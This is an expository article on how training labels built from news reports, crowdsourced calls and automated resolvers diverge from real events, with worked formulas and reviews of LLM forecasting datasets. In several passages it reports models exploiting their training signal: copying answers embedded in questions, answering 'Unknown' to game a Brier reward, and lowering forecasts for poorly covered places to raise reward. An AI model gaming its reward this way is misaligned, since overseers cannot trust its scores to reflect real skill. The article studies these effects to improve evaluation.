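# When training labels come from what gets reported rather than what happened

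## How a report becomes a training label

Supervised machine learning uses labelled examples, such as an email marked "spam" or a scan with a diagnosis. Developers want each label to match the facts, but for floods, crimes, infections, coups and failed experiments they usually have only a record that somebody made. How complete that record is depends on who was there, whether they reported what happened, and who passed the report on.

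New York City residents report flooded streets to the city's 311 service line, and the city uses the reports to decide where to send help after a storm. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) took the reports that followed Hurricane Ida in September 2021 and labeled each of 2,221 census tracts 1 if anyone there had reported a street flood and 0 if no one had. A 0 can mean that no street flooded or that nobody reported the flood. Pooling three storms, they estimate that the chance of a flooded tract producing a report ranges from near 0.1 to 0.9 across tracts, and that the average rate is 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents. A model trained on these labels to predict flooding would partly learn where residents are more likely to report it.

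Here y is the event (1 if the flood happened, 0 if not) and s is the reported label, which the model trains on. The same gap between event and report appears in photo tags and captions, where the computer-vision paper *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) separated "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying".

### From event to label

Several steps lie between y and s. Somebody has to notice the event, and somebody has to report it in a newspaper, a journal or a police file. A compiler then gathers the reports into a dataset, and a rule turns each entry into a label or, in reinforcement learning, a reward, which is the number the model is trained to increase.

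Some language-model pipelines now automate every step after an article is published. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) take English-language news up to a cutoff date and generate yes-or-no questions about what will happen next. A separate language model acts as the resolver, which reads later articles and determines how each question turned out. The model in training receives only the earlier news, gives a probability, and is rewarded based on the resolver's answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes resolved events as a source of "automated ground-truth labels". That description is close enough for a national election, since every outlet reports the winner. But for a raid on a village with no correspondent nearby, the label records whether an article appeared rather than whether the raid happened. Turtel and colleagues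 list "coverage gaps" among their limitations.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, matched 470 natural disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020 against about 42 million articles in three languages. The median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French. Labels built from the French articles alone would have been 0 for at least half of these events, barring articles that the matching missed. Coverage was most closely associated with the number of deaths and the wealth of the affected country. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa may need 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage on American television news. These results probably overstate how much the news covers, because the attacks came from a database that itself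 draws on media sources, and the sample included only those with the most casualties. An attack that no one wrote about is therefore missing from both the sample and the articles.

The record can differ from events in four ways. One is omission, where an event never enters the record. The reporting probability, c(x), is the chance that an event is recorded, where x is the information the model has about the case, such as its place, date and type. Another is a false report, which is an entry for an event that did not happen, and f(x) is the chance that a non-event produces one. Agostini and colleagues assume there are no false reports, but a resolver that misreads an article creates them.

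Reporting delay makes the label depend on when the developer collects the data. In the Ida data, 177 tracts reported a flood within roughly the first four hours, and 346 reported one over the following days, at least 169 of them for the first time. Labels frozen at hour four would have been 0 for all the tracts that first reported later, whether or not water was already in the street. So c(x) rises with the age of the record. Epidemiologists correct recent counts for this delay using methods called nowcasting. Delay also shifts dates when, as in Turtel and colleagues' work, an outcome is dated by the publication of the earliest source that supports it.

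The last departure is selection into the dataset, which happens when a case's outcome affects its chance of becoming a training example. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence. A signed ceasefire leaves articles behind, but a proposed one that quietly comes to nothing may leave none, in which case the question drops out. Unlike an omission, which keeps the case but gives it the wrong label, selection removes the case, so the remaining labels may all be correct.

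### The reported rate

Leave selection aside for the moment and let p(x) be the true probability of the event. A case can end up with s = 1 by two routes. Either the event happens and enters the record, or it does not happen and a false report appears. Adding the two gives the reported rate:

P(s=1|x) = c(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x))

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this in slightly different notation, along with the inverse, p = (r − f)/(c − f), where r is the reported rate. The inverse requires c to be greater than f. If events and non-events are equally likely to produce an entry, the denominator is zero and the record carries no information about the event.

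False reports matter most for rare events. Suppose an event has probability 0.001, half of these events get reported, and a non-event produces a false report with probability 0.002. The reported rate is then about 0.0025, and about four fifths of the reports are false.

Omissions do their damage at ordinary rates too. Take two regions with no false reports and count over 1,000 weeks in each:

| | True probability p | Reporting probability c | Weeks with an event | Weeks with a reported event | Reported rate |
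|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.09 |
| Region B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 0.06 |

Region B has three times as many events as region A but looks safer because A's reporting rate is 4.5 times B's (0.9 against 0.2), which more than offsets the difference in events.

### Why better training does not help

Careful scoring makes this problem worse, even for a good forecaster. Forecasters and their trainers use proper scoring rules, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as rules whose expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the outcome's true distribution. A rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Two standard examples for a forecast q are the Brier score, (q − s)², and the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what occurred.

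The outcome in these formulas is whatever the scorer plugs in, and here the scorer plugs in s. If s equals 1 with probability r, the expected Brier score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = r. In region B, a forecaster who knows the true rate and answers 0.30 has an expected penalty of 0.114 on the reported labels, compared with 0.056 for one who answers 0.06. If they were scored on the events themselves, the forecaster who answers 0.30 would have the lower expected penalty, 0.210 compared with 0.268.

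Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that, under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast for each x is the conditional distribution of the variable being scored. More data, a larger model, a longer training run or a different strictly proper rule would therefore all bring the forecast closer to 0.06. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model under five proper rules and got Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.173, compared with 0.186 before training. Calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies) differed more between the rules. Their resolver took outcomes from later news articles. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports by a given date, and such an announcement would very likely be reported. For events that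 can go unreported, the best-scoring forecast is the same under all five rules, and it is wrong.

Meteorologists, whose instruments also err, have developed a correction. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) describes a corrected score, due to Ferro, that is computed from the flawed observation but has the same average as the original score would have on the truth. For region B, with c = 0.2, the corrected penalty is q² when there is no report, as before, and 5(1 − q)² − 4q² when there is one. The expected penalty becomes 0.30(1 − q)² + 0.70q², which is lowest at the correct value, q = 0.30. But the 5 and the 4 depend on c. If a developer believed that c was 0.6, the same method would give a different correction, and the expected penalty would be lowest at q = 0.10.

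### What the record alone cannot settle

Nothing in the record shows which of those developers is right. A reported rate of 0.06 fits p = 0.30 with c = 0.2, p = 0.10 with c = 0.6, and p = 0.06 with perfect reporting. Ten thousand more weeks of reports would give a very precise estimate of the reported rate, but p and c would still be unknown. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys positive-unlabeled learning, which trains classifiers from known positives and examples of unknown status. It explains that an example without a positive label is either a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled, and concludes that the method requires some assumption about the labelling or the data.

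Adams, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Models from Data with Measurement Error*, prove three ways to correct survey data in which mothers under-report smoking or opioid use during pregnancy. One uses a reporting rate known from elsewhere. Another, if that rate is unknown, uses a second record that misses events independently of the first. Suppose a hospital log in region B records 120 of the 300 events, and 24 of those 120 also appear in the news. Then the news reported 24/120 = 0.2 of the events in the hospital log, and its 60 reported events imply 60/0.2 = 300 real ones. This method is called capture-recapture. If the records aren't independent, because severe events are more likely to reach both the hospital and the newspaper, the overlap is too large, so the estimated reporting rate c is too high and the estimated count too low.

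The remaining option is to assume a shape for the true probability. If it follows a logistic curve, which levels off at 1, and c is the same everywhere, then the reported rate levels off at c. In theory, this makes it possible to estimate c from a single flawed record, but any error in the assumed curve passes into the estimate. Agostini and colleagues use geography instead, reasoning that a tract with no reports probably flooded if its neighbours all reported floods. Even in simulations that generated floods from their own model, among tracts with no reports, their method ranked a flooded one above a dry one only 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

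Adams and colleagues prefer error-free validation data when it is available. *Integrated Weak Learning* (2022) likewise finds that unreliable labels alone cannot guarantee recovery of the true model when we don't know how their errors arise, but that in practice a relatively small number of reliable labels is enough to get a useful model.

### Selection into the dataset

Selection needs its own formula, which is simplest in odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event:

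odds among included cases = true odds × P(included | event, x) / P(included | no event, x)

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, use Bayes' rule in logarithmic form to derive how the odds change when events and non-events are kept at different rates. Take 1,000 questions of which 200 come true, so the odds are 0.25. Suppose 90% of the events leave enough evidence to settle the question, but only 30% of the non-events do. The dataset then keeps 180 events and 240 non-events. The odds triple to 0.75 and the apparent probability rises from 20% to 43%, even though every label is correct. A model with a perfect score on this dataset would overstate every probability.

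If the ratio is the same for every x, the damage is limited. Epidemiologists rely on this when they recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy controls. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that the odds ratio between an exposure and a disease is unchanged if selection depends on only one of them. When selection depends on both, two unrelated diseases can appear associated. Fithian and Hastie warn about simplified models with an invented example in which eating oatmeal raises disease risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the fitted model ignores this interaction. The model gives oatmeal an odds ratio of about 4 when fitted to the full population, but 0.44 when fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal appear protective.

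### When the bias is harmless

If the reporting probability c is the same for every x and there are no false reports, then P(s=1|x) = c·p(x), and as Bekker and Davis note, the ranking of cases stays the same. Someone who only wants to know which ten districts to visit first can use the reported labels as they are. The ranking also stays the same if likelier events are better reported, since that only widens the differences between cases. It can change when reporting is worst where events are most common, as in region B.

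Even a constant c distorts probabilities and can change decisions that depend on a threshold. With c = 0.5, an event that is 80% likely has a 40% chance of being reported, so a classifier with a threshold of one half will predict "no" instead of "yes". Anyone who knows c can correct this by dividing the predicted probability by c. Sometimes no correction is needed because the user wants to predict the reports themselves. For example, a 311 call centre planning its staffing needs to predict calls.

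*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which automatic checkers reward a language model's answers and sometimes make mistakes. It uses the same error formula, with c − f scaling the learning signal. Random errors mostly slow training down. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test by about four points. Errors that follow a pattern in the model's answers can do much more harm. A checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy on an arithmetic task from 85.6% to 0.6%. Reporting gaps are somewhere in between. They depend on the question, so the model cannot trigger them by its choice of words. But a model that answers with a probability can learn to give lower numbers for places that get little news coverage, and doing so will increase its reward.

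### Three tests of what a model learned

When a trained model scores well on reported labels, a coverage-only baseline is an easy first check on how much of the score comes from facts about events. This baseline is a simple model that sees only signs of coverage or wording, such as the number of past articles about a country or the phrasing of the question. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, the benchmark does not require those facts.

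A high score from a model that sees only part of the input is a finding about the benchmark, and a model given the whole input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a task where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70% right, against 91% for a model that saw both. They then took examples that a crude model could already get right and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. The full model got between 75% and 90% of the rewritten examples right for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the other, so it had mostly used the context even though it could have ignored it. A low score from a partial-input model doesn't show that a dataset is free of trivial patterns either. Feng, Wallace and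 Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when a model sees the whole input, so every partial-input model fails on them.

Shuffling the factual inputs directly tests whether the trained model uses them. The tester swaps the facts between cases, ideally ones with similar coverage, leaves everything else unchanged and scores the model again. If the score barely changes, the model was not using the facts. A drop is harder to interpret, because the facts may predict reporting as well as events. Death tolls correlate with news coverage, for example, so a model could rely heavily on them and still be predicting coverage rather than events.

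Separating those two requires a reference measurement, which is an independent measurement of the event itself. In the flood study, Agostini and colleagues compared a version of their model in which every tract reports at the same rate with one in which rates vary by neighbourhood. The two versions were about equally good at ranking which tracts would file later reports, scoring 0.682 and 0.680 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In simulations where the true floods were known and reporting varied, the first version scored 0.520 at finding unreported floods, close to chance, and the second scored 0.642. The scores based on later reports did not reveal this difference.

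The reference sample can be small if its cases are chosen at random rather than from the record. In region B, a check of 400 randomly chosen weeks would find about 120 with an event and put the true rate at 0.30, give or take 0.05. That would rule out rates of both 0.10 and 0.06. Someone has to go and look, as one team of sociologists did when they sent researchers into neighbourhoods to write down the condition of the streets.

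## Forecasting questions written from news articles

Most events that language models learn to forecast have no reference measurement. Developers need thousands of questions with known answers, and many now get both from news articles. One language model reads an article and writes a question that the article answers, and another model trains on the result. Most of these labels are correct, but the selection of questions is biased because whether a question gets written depends on what happened.

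### Why developers use the news

A model can practise forecasting on past events that happened after its training data ends, because it has not seen the outcomes. Developers first took questions about such events from websites where people post questions and forecast the answers, such as Metaculus, Manifold (which uses play money) and Polymarket (real money). These sites do not supply many good questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that in each month of late 2024, more than half of the questions resolved on Manifold had attracted fewer than 12 forecasters, including one about whether its author would lift weights that day.

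Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, give two more reasons. Most questions on these sites have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reasons badly will often be right anyway, and training then rewards the bad reasoning. The choice of subjects is also skewed, since all the sites overrepresent US politics and Polymarket adds many questions about cryptocurrency prices. News covers more subjects, arrives every day and is cheap to convert into questions. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 generating OpenForesight, a training set of 52,183 questions.

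### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

They started with 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025, taken from a public archive of web news. Forbes supplied 44% of them, the Hindustan Times supplied 32%, and the rest came from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN. Reuters and the Associated Press block the archive's crawler.

The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three candidate questions per article, 744,963 in all. Each came with background, a date, a rule for deciding the answer, and the answer, usually one to three words copied from the article. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

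A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked the candidates and rejected 60%, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. It kept the best remaining question from each article, which left 157,260. Removing questions that gave away their answers left 150,500. Chandak and colleagues then dropped questions with numerical answers, leaving 62,279, and questions that resolved before 2024, leaving 52,183, or 7% of the candidates. About 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places.

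Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, although the instructions forbade it. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer string caught the rest.

To test the effect of this step, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data. The model got worse at forecasting with 30,000 raw questions. It improved with 30,000 questions that had the giveaways removed, and improved further with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. They suspect that the raw questions taught the model a shortcut. It could get rewarded for copying the answer out of the question without learning to forecast, which wouldn't help it on questions that don't contain the answer.

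### How the reward works

During training, the model receives a question and up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. It makes eight attempts, each with a guess and a probability q that the guess is right. Training reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the eight.

Chandak and colleagues first tried a version of the Brier score that gives 2q − q² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the probability the model assigns to its guess. If the guess is right with probability r, the expected score is 2qr − q². This is highest at q = r, where it equals r², so the score rewards honest probabilities. But on a hard question with r = 0.1, the best expected score is 0.01, hardly more than the zero that a model gets for answering "Unknown" with probability 0. The model they trained this way gave that answer on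 about 40% of questions.

To fix this, they added one point for a correct guess. This raises the best expected score on the hard question to 0.11, so the question becomes worth trying. The extra point does not depend on q, so q = r is still the best report. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

A guess counts as correct here if it matches the article. To check the data, Chandak and colleagues gave a larger model each question with its source article, and the model answered 95% correctly. This is good evidence that the questions fit their articles, but it can't show whether the articles are a fair sample of what might have happened.

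### Testing on other outlets

The final test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, written from articles in Al Jazeera English, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV. None of the training questions came from these outlets. The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. Training another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

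So the model had learned more than Forbes's reporting habits. But a similar pipeline generated the test questions, and Fox News and NDTV, like Forbes, tend to report things that happened. A model that had learned this tendency would also score well on questions from the new outlets. The test set also kept only questions that a model with a search engine could answer, which favours outcomes that were clearly documented online.

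News articles also sometimes describe events that are weeks or months old, so a question written from one may ask the model to "predict" something that other outlets have already reported. For the test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model search for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and only 64% of questions passed. They skipped this step for the training set because of the cost, so some training passages may contain the answer even though they are a month older than the question's recorded date.

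### Why questions written afterwards favour events

Suppose that a port has a 5% chance of a strike in any given month. Strikes make news, so a pipeline that works from articles ends up with a question about 80% of them. A month without a strike is rarely news, but now and then a paper reports that talks have averted one, and the pipeline writes a question about 2% of the quiet months. These figures are invented. Over 1,000 months:

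| | Months | Share that yield a question | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| No strike | 950 | 2% | 19 |

The answer is yes for 40 of the dataset's 59 questions, or 68%. The selection formula gives the same result. The true odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and multiplying them by the ratio of the two inclusion rates, 0.80/0.02 = 40, gives odds of about 2.1 in the dataset.

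On the 59 questions, a forecaster who answers 0.05 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.22 for one who answers 0.68. Over all 1,000 months, their penalties would be 0.05 and 0.44 respectively, so training on the 59 questions would push a good forecaster's answers away from the true rate.

Reporters also stop covering subjects that are no longer newsworthy. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked a forecaster to predict the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. A pipeline that generates questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to produce this one, because few reporters cover a company that no longer exists.

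### What a small classifier could answer

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built Daily Oracle, one of the larger datasets of this kind. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they picked six articles from American outlets such as CNN and NPR and had a language model write two yes-or-no questions and two four-choice questions about each. After filtering, they had 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 four-choice ones. They acknowledge that working from news overlooks "potential events that never occur and thus never appear in the news".

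They balanced the yes-or-no questions by telling the model to write one with each answer. About half the answers are therefore "yes", but the "yes" questions describe something from the article, while the "no" questions describe something the model made up, often by altering what the article reported. One example asks whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. A reader who knows nothing about the trial might guess "no" from the phrasing. The four-choice questions have a similar weakness, since the correct option comes from the article and the model invents the other three.

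Many of the "yes" questions are also far too specific. One asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. The answer is yes, but nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and anyone who was asked should have given a probability close to zero. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are ones no one would have asked in advance, though they call this judgement subjective. In a dataset like this one, detail can be a sign that the event took place, even though each added detail makes an event less likely in the world.

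To measure how much such signs reveal, Paleka and colleagues ran what was in effect a coverage-only baseline. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to pick the answer from the question and its options, without any news articles. They then tested it on later questions than those used for training. Because DeBERTa dates from 2021, its original training data could not have included the outcomes.

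| Questions | Chance | DeBERTa's accuracy | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four choices | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| Same pipeline rebuilt with newer models and better prompts | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold, balanced yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus, balanced yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

(The paper's main text gives a similar figure, over 80%, for Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions. The figures here are from its appendix, which describes the experiment.)

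For comparison, Dai and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested without articles, got 62% of the four-choice questions from 2024 right. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DeBERTa had trained on thousands of questions from the same pipeline and Claude had not. But any model trained on such questions has the same advantage. The drop from 80% to 55% suggests that better question-writing removes much of the problem, though 55% is still more than twice the accuracy of guessing.

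These scores, like those of any partial-input baseline, do not show that larger models rely on the giveaways, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the flaws would lower any published results. But Chandak and colleagues' run on raw questions is a reason for concern, because the model apparently did use the shortcut in the data.

### Mirrored questions

One partial remedy is to write a near-copy of each question with the opposite answer. If an article reports that schools in Nevada closed, the pipeline also generates a question about a place where they stayed open. A model then can't score well by always leaning towards "yes".

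Mirroring keeps the over-specific questions and sets the rate of "yes" answers to 50%, which is also wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that 12% of 200 questions people had written on forecasting sites resolved yes. If the questions were otherwise alike, the selection formula implies that a model trained on a dataset with 50% "yes" answers would give odds about seven times too high on questions with a true rate of 12%. It would assign 83% to an event with a true probability of 40%.

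### Open-ended questions

OpenForesight's questions are open-ended, so they need no invented answer options. A model asked to name Ukraine's next prime minister can't guess the answer by comparing the wording of four options, and it can't get half of such questions right by chance, as it could with yes-or-no questions.

However, the question assumes that parliament will confirm somebody by 17 July. If the vote had been postponed, there would have been no article about the new prime minister and so no question. A model trained on such questions gets practice predicting who will be involved in an event and where it will happen, but almost no practice predicting whether it will happen at all. In the selection formula, non-events have an inclusion rate close to zero.

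Chandak and colleagues' experiments fit this. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions from Forbes articles, and its accuracy on open-ended questions from The Guardian rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. Its performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus did not improve. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold helped on Metaculus but barely helped on the open-ended questions. The cause might be the answer format as much as the missing non-events, and the experiment can't separate the two. They added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions to the final model's training data because they found that the model needed them to do well on yes-or-no questions.

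### Asking before the outcome

A more thorough remedy is to write the question without knowing the answer. Turtel and colleagues do this in *Future-as-Label* by giving the question-writing model only articles from before a cutoff date. In the port strike example, the union's threat to walk out would then produce a question whether or not the union eventually did. This works as long as the question-writing model did not learn the outcome in training.

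They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, using the log score as the reward. They tested it on 500 more questions from the same pipeline and 293 that people had written on Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. After training, its Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 on the pipeline's questions and from 0.247 to 0.179 on the Metaculus questions. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.226 and 0.211.

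Selection can still occur when questions are resolved, because the resolver discards those it can't settle, such as one about a threatened strike that never happened, if the press didn't report that. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by relying largely on sources that publish a result either way. Its system collects candidate events from 72 websites every day, has a model forecast the next day's outcomes, and fetches the results the following evening. For example, one question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given range, and a weather service publishes the temperature whatever it is. The system doesn't score a question if the site hasn't published the result in time, so a delay that depended on the outcome would still skew the data.

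Questions that people wrote in advance can also be a biased sample if the developer keeps only those that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a dataset assembled in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues could be answered by this sort of reasoning. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports a related effect in data from Metaculus. When an event has no fixed date, the resolved questions are the ones where it came early, which makes forecasters who expected it soon look more accurate than they are. Developers can avoid this bias by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been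 confirmed by the day they assembled the dataset. This excludes some questions, and good ones are already scarce.

### Training on market questions

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, went back to prediction markets for their questions. They used only 1,028 events from Polymarket but got 3,965 training tasks by having the model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a news archive that stops at the forecast date, reads what it finds, and gives a probability for each listed outcome.

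The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later Polymarket events, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on 343 questions from FutureX, a separate benchmark. This version of the score adds up the errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2, so it can't be compared with Turtel and colleagues' figures. The trained model's forecasts were still clearly worse than the market's prices.

Ye and colleagues also rebuilt the OpenForesight recipe for the same model, with 52,183 new open-ended questions from news articles. This gives the most direct comparison between the two sources of questions:

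| Training for GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| 52,183 questions written from news | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| 1,028 Polymarket events, several dates each | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Training on questions written from news articles made the forecasts worse on Polymarket and better on FutureX. The news may not have caused the worse result, because several other things differed. The model trained on these questions had learned to work from passages it was given, and in the test it made fewer searches and other tool calls than the untrained model (8.3 per forecast against 12.4). It also trained without the yes-or-no questions that Chandak and colleagues had found necessary.

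The scoring on Polymarket also put the model at a disadvantage. The model gives a probability for only one answer, and Ye and colleagues spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options, about seven on average. If two of eight candidates are well ahead and the model gives one of them 0.4, its penalty is 1.04 when the other wins, compared with 0.53 for a model that can give both 0.4. The model's accuracy, which does not depend on this rule, rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.8%. The intervals around the two Brier scores also overlap, so the apparent harm may not be real.

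Questions drawn from prediction markets are also biased. Ye and colleagues note that their training data reflect what Polymarket's users like to bet on. A port strike in a small country is unlikely to get either a market or an article in Forbes.

### How much of the gain is forecasting skill

Turtel and colleagues' result on Metaculus is the best evidence that these models learn something beyond the quirks of their training questions. People wrote the Metaculus questions, so they wouldn't contain any telltale phrasing from the pipeline. The models also improved more on these questions (0.068) than on the pipeline's own (0.045). If they had learned only shortcuts, they should have improved more on the pipeline's questions.

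It is less clear what the model learned. Its starting score of 0.247 is almost the same as the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who always gives the true overall rate b scores b(1 − b), which equals the trained model's 0.179 when b is about 23%. If fewer than 23% of the 293 questions resolved yes, that constant forecast would have beaten the trained model. This is quite possible, since the rate was 15% for the Metaculus questions in the sample that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* examined. Turtel and colleagues compare their model with other language models but not with a constant forecast. They do report that its calibration error on Metaculus fell by half, from 0.218 to 0.104, which would fit a model that had mainly learned to make less confident forecasts or to predict "no" more often. Both changes are useful in forecasting,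 but neither requires more knowledge of the events.

In a test that comes closer to separating the two, Ye and colleagues asked their models to forecast the Polymarket events from the question alone, without articles. Training improved the score from 0.801 to 0.765. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771, so the trained model was barely better than that and the untrained one was worse. The trained model had apparently learned very little from the wording of the questions about which outcomes come true, and most of this gain probably came from becoming less overconfident. When both models read the same articles, the trained one was ahead by about 0.06, compared with 0.035 without articles, so some of the improvement seems to come from making better use of evidence.

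All of these tests concern events that the press follows. Turtel and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their strong result on Metaculus, where questions often deal with prominent events that get plenty of coverage. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a trained forecaster, EF-8B, was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they did not. Part of that gap must come from differences in difficulty, since an election with two known candidates is easier to predict than a surprise appointment. Even so, a high average score on well-covered events is a poor guide to how the model would do on a raid in a district with no reporters, where it would have few articles to use.

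## Outcomes decided by reading published sources

Writing a question before its outcome is known removes one source of bias, but the outcome still has to be determined afterwards. Automated pipelines use a language model for this, and forecasting sites usually use people. Both rely on published sources, so they can be wrong when nobody published the outcome or when they fail to find where it was published.

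### Resolving 1,499 questions with language models

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, FutureSearch, uses to write and resolve forecasting questions. In autumn 2025, language-model agents with web access turned 2,000 news articles and 500 company revenue forecasts into 14,073 questions. Other agents removed any that seemed ambiguous, weak or hard to resolve automatically, leaving 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of the year.

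In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, one with a different prompt. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 of these questions and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions that had been given answers should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly above 4% because they started by treating every possible error rate as equally likely.

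The expert judged that 3 of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the system caught only one of them. All three depended on data that did not exist, so neither "yes" nor "no" could have been correct. A US government shutdown had halted the data collection for one question, and the sources each question allowed never published the figure for the other two.

The three Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues say that Gemini tends to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allow the source. Their prompt may also contribute, because its answer field accepts only true or false. An agent must use a separate field for weaknesses to report that a question has no answer.

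### How silence becomes "no"

A resolver often has to establish that something did not happen before answering "no", and publishers seldom report that an event didn't occur. For a prominent event, finding no reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. Bosse and colleagues point out, for example, that everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland.

Another of their questions asked whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain executive orders. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they took a lack of Google results to mean that OFAC had added no names. The list is public, but checking it requires using a database, and most current agents have trouble with search forms, pages that load more content on a click, and long PDFs. The reporting probability c(x) therefore depends here on both the chance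 that somebody publishes a record of the event and the chance that the resolver finds it.

If there are no false reports, the probability that an event happened although the resolver found nothing is

p(1 − c) / (1 − cp)

If an event has p = 0.3 and c is 0.99, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.4%, and "no" is a safe answer. If c is 0.4, finding nothing lowers it only to 20%, so a resolver that answers "no" will be wrong one time in five.

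Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will act within three months "almost invariably resolve NO". They attribute this to large institutions being slow, which is plausible. But some of these steps get little coverage, and a resolver that treats a lack of coverage as "no" would also increase the number of "no" answers. One question asked whether the EU or Italy would formalize financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. They list it among the hardest to resolve because the press might not have reported such a step. A random check of 100 questions contains too few like this to show how often the resolver misses one. Careful human resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,058 "no" answers would take about 230 hours.

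### What happens when unclear cases are dropped

A resolver can also decline to answer in unclear cases, as Turtel and colleagues' does. This avoids some false "no" labels but favours places and subjects with plenty of coverage.

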